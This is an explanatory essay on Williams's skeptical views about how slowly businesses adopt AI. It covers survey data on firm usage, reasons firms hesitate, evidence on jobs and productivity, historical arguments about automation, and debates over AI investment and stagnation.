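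New technologies spread at an increasing pace for two centuries. The article claims that their spread has slowed since the mid-2000s, even though consumers adopt new apps faster than ever. In 2020 just 1.6% of American firms used machine learning and 6.7% of manufacturers used 3D printing. A fifth of firms in the rich world had no website. These low shares do not show that a technology is spreading slowly unless one also knows how long earlier technologies took to reach the same point. The figure for cloud computing is better evidence, because the share of business workflows running on the cloud had stayed at about 25% for five years.

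The article also finds a widening productivity gap between firms. Output per worker at Britain's most productive firms rose from £98,000 in 2010 to £108,500 in 2019, after inflation, but did not rise at the least productive. Williams and Ramani suggest three reasons why new technology spreads slowly. Recent inventions may be less useful than electricity was, and harder to use. Competition has weakened, with fewer new firms and fewer workers changing jobs and taking ideas with them. Heavily regulated industries, such as health care and construction, now make up a quarter of American GDP.

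They thought AI might do better. Almost any firm can imagine a use for it, and software companies were adding it to word processors and programming tools that people already had. But the largest gains would come only when firms reorganised around it, which takes time and money. Bosses also worried about sending their data elsewhere. In one survey, about 40% of small American firms had no interest in AI tools.

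Cost was another obstacle. A complex query to the latest version of ChatGPT could cost $1-2, so 20 of them in an hour would cost more than the median American earned in that time. But AI would be more expensive than a person only if each query did less than about three minutes of the person's work. By early 2025 Steve Hsu, the host of the Manifold podcast, said that the AI agents his company builds for customer service cost less than a tenth as much per hour as people. Firms were still reluctant to buy them, so price was evidently not the main problem.

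### How many firms use AI

Williams told Hsu that their writing on AI, and the newspaper's, had been "on the more bearish side of things". They called AI "completely amazing" and said they used it all the time. Their doubts were about businesses, which drive productivity growth. Citing OECD figures from memory, they said half of American businesses had no website until about the mid-2000s.

They thought the best data on AI came from the Census Bureau's frequent survey of American firms. It showed 4-5% of firms using AI in September 2023 and about 7% in early 2025. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure to perhaps 12-13%, because large firms were more likely to use AI. "Even I have been surprised by how slow it's been," Williams said. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, enthusiasts predicted a take-off in 2024. When that did not happen, they moved the predicted date to the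 autumn or to early 2025.

Williams described the increase as small, but the share of American businesses using AI had grown by between 40% and 75% in under a year and a half. At that rate, it would have reached 11-14% by late 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that the survey now showed a quarter of American businesses using AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

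Part of that jump comes from a change in the question. Williams remembered the survey as asking whether firms were "meaningfully" using AI for something big. It actually asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, so a firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could reasonably answer no. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an unsigned Free exchange column in The Economist from the summer of 2024, gave a figure of 5.1% based on that wording. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so the 7% and 25% figures aren't directly comparable.

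Even when asked the broader question, three-quarters of firms say they don't use AI, more than three and a half years after GPT-4. Williams was right to doubt the predictions of a sudden take-off. But AI is spreading much faster than the tractor did, and the survey cannot show how many of the firms using AI have reorganised anything.

### Why firms hesitate

Most of the interview's explanations began with Hsu's trouble selling his product. He said call-centre managers are judged mainly on whether anything goes wrong. A manager who hands 80% of the work to a machine he doesn't understand takes a risk and may lose his job, while the savings go to the company. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person making a decision has different interests from the people he is supposed to serve.

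For example, the head of customer support at a large food-delivery company told Hsu that customer-support heads at older firms would take the meeting, because their finance chiefs had been reading about AI in The Economist, and then stall until they could retire.

Williams suggested that the speed of adoption depends on the complexity of both the technology and the firm. A chatbot is much easier to install than electricity or a factory system. But American firms are far larger than they were when electricity arrived, and more people have a say in their decisions. The point about chatbots seems to conflict with the 2023 article's claim that firms would have to reorganise themselves to get the most from AI. Both claims can be true if a firm can start using AI with little effort but needs much more to profit from it. But then the share of firms using AI at all should have risen quickly.

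Hsu found that young, growing companies were much more willing to buy, since they had no existing department to protect. Williams replied that AI would then depend on a steady supply of new firms, and that Americans start businesses at a much lower rate than in the 1960s and 1970s, despite a rise during the pandemic. They also speculated that people in the West had come to care more about avoiding large losses than making large gains, perhaps because they are richer or because social media publicises every failure.

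Customers may object too. Hsu said Taco Bell was introducing AI to take drive-through orders while an employee listened in, but that neither the fast-food chain nor its franchisees knew how diners would react. This was the only part of the conversation that came close to Williams's 2021 argument that people often pay for human contact.

All this is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from Hsu, who has a product to sell and so has reason to blame his customers' incentives before the product. He acknowledged that managers might be right to fear unforeseen failures, such as a hack that shut down the whole service. A later unsigned article in The Economist, *Investors bet on AI boom even as business adoption but workplace usage*, suggests a simpler reason for hesitation, which is that current models may not do enough for most firms. It cites a Goldman Sachs index of companies that stood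 to gain most from using AI, whose shares had recently trailed the market.

### Jobs and productivity

Williams also told Hsu that AI had not yet affected employment or productivity growth. Without naming anyone, Williams called it "very odd" that economists at prestigious universities were unwilling even to discuss AI's slow adoption.

This still looked right for employment as a whole in 2026. In July, EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), a podcast interview with Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute, found AI's effects easy to see in share prices and investment but not in labour markets. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, said the same month that "the world is not changing as fast as they predicted", according to MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn't coming anytime soon* (2026). Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*,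 cites a Financial Times report on nearly 22,000 American companies, in which those investing most in AI had increased their white-collar staff by 10.2% and their entry-level staff by 12%. Growing companies have more to spend on AI, so these figures do not show that AI creates jobs, but they are hard to reconcile with widespread cuts.

The evidence on young workers fits Williams's argument less well. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they agree with Williams about the labour market as a whole.

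It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think-tank, shows that the share of young people in work fell among those with and without degrees, and slightly more among those without. Call-centre and data-entry jobs, which AI might replace, employed only about 3% of young workers. A reader of the analysis replied that graduates who lose office jobs may take work that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees. The Stanford researchers grouped workers by occupation, not education, so both findings can be true.

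Williams's claim about productivity has held up fairly well. American labour productivity "has accelerated noticeably" in recent years, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article excerpted in Bennett School's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026). But some of that acceleration came when few firms were using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock-market boom. That is the effect of spending on AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large". Carl Benedikt Frey, whose estimate of jobs at risk Williams had discussed in 2021, also warns in Partridge's interview *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026) that new technology need not raise productivity.

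### The argument from history

Williams discussed jobs again on 14 May 2026 in The Economist's *Fired alarm* (2026), an episode of its podcast The Intelligence. According to the programme's notes, the discussion accepted that predictions of a labour-market revolution might be right, but stressed that one would be unprecedented. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), an unsigned article, covered the same theme that day. Williams may have written it, but the podcast notes do not identify Williams as its author.

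The article relies on research by Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who found that GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. The article argues that if technology has never raised output faster than that, it cannot have destroyed jobs very quickly either. Farming's share of English employment has fallen since the 16th century without a sudden collapse.

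The obvious counterexample is the Industrial Revolution, when real wages in Britain barely rose between 1790 and 1840. Historians call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, one of the subjects of *The Classical School*. But according to the article, wages had grown just as slowly in the previous half-century, and the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860. The article attributes much of the hardship to war and grain tariffs, which made food expensive.

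National averages can hide the people who lose most. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Alberto Garzón cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson showing that automation cut handloom weavers' real wages by at least 25% and that the weavers had no new trade to enter. Garzón also recalls that David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that replacing labour with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

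The newspaper does not claim that history rules out mass unemployment. It says to watch for heavy job losses in many industries, and for American GDP per person growing faster than 2.5% a year while profits jump and wages lag. It expects any disruption to show up in a recession, when firms have to make radical changes. American unemployment is still low, so such a recession has yet to come. A leader in the same issue, also released as The Economist's *Preparing for the AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), urged governments to prepare a safety-net anyway.

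The Economist has also published four unsigned articles on the subject, which count as the newspaper's view and not Williams's. *What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?* (July 2024) doubted that AI was transforming business. The others doubted that AI was to blame for people's "job woes" (November 2025), warned coding students of "bad news" (May 2026) and called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing" (August 2026).

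Some of its figures are also disputed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, challenged a claim from January 2026 that America had 21% more paralegals than three years earlier. The post compared the newspaper's job figures with official data and reported three significant problems.

### Bad writing and lost thinking

Williams worried that AI might even lower productivity by making text too easy to produce. They joked about one person asking ChatGPT to turn notes into a presentation and another asking it to turn the presentation back into notes. They also suspected that America's tax code had grown longer because computers made it easier to write and print, though they admitted that such correlations were simplistic.

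Hsu described a meeting at his genomics company, which was considering a laboratory in Saudi Arabia. A junior employee had researched the country's labour law, rents and regulations. After about half an hour, he realised that her presentation was superficial chatbot material that answered none of the questions the company needed to settle. Williams said they heard many stories like it.

Williams was more troubled by an argument, adapted from the investor and essayist Paul Graham, that people who get someone else to do their research and writing stop thinking. Williams said that as a journalist they sometimes learned what they didn't know only by trying to write it down clearly. This harm would not appear in a survey of AI use, and a firm might not notice it for years. Williams expected good taste and obscure sources, such as library books and forgotten BBC documentaries, to become more valuable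 as chatbots made conventional information easy to find.

### Investment and stagnation

Williams was undecided about whether technology companies were spending too much on AI. Hsu thought their shares were in a bubble, unless investors would wait five or ten years for the revenue or expected a superintelligence to start curing diseases. Williams answered that companies were also afraid of missing out, because one that refused to build data centres would look foolish if a rival's AI cured cancer. Williams therefore used the fear of loss to explain both why most firms bought too little AI and why a few might be buying too much. The two explanations are consistent because the two groups fear different losses, but the theory is hard to disprove if it can explain both outcomes.

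Williams quoted Goldman Sachs's question about what trillion-dollar problem a trillion dollars of AI spending would solve. But Williams also noted that investment was close to its usual level relative to the companies' cash flows, unlike in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Microsoft said its AI revenue had grown faster than its cloud revenue once did, for a similar outlay. Williams wondered whether its managers had an incentive to count other spending as AI spending to make the numbers add up. "I just go back and forth on this question," they said. Williams did not discuss AI safety or catastrophic risk in the interview or in the 2023 article with Ramani.

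Williams was much surer about Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who had long argued that technological progress was slowing. Hsu said Cowen now believed that AI would make progress very fast. Williams thought Cowen was "way too bullish" and preferred a distinction, associated with the investor Peter Thiel, between bits (computing) and atoms (everything physical). Average travel speeds in Britain rose for much of the 19th and 20th centuries but are now falling. The Empire State Building went up in about a year, which Williams thought would never happen now. Williams thought the idea that AI alone could undo this stagnation was "just completely wrong".

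Hsu agreed that progress in travel and building had slowed, but disputed the distinction. He said engineers had improved microchips, which are made of atoms, by factors of a million. He also thought physics explained some of the stagnation, because faster aircraft burn much more fuel and cause sonic booms. Williams conceded the point about chips but claimed that airliners could easily fly 20-30% faster if regulations allowed it.

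Hsu is more convincing about aircraft, since airlines have their own reasons to save fuel. But regulation is a stronger objection to Cowen than the list of slow buildings and journeys, which shows only that progress was slow before AI. If planning rules are delaying a building, an AI that designs it in an afternoon will not get it built much sooner.
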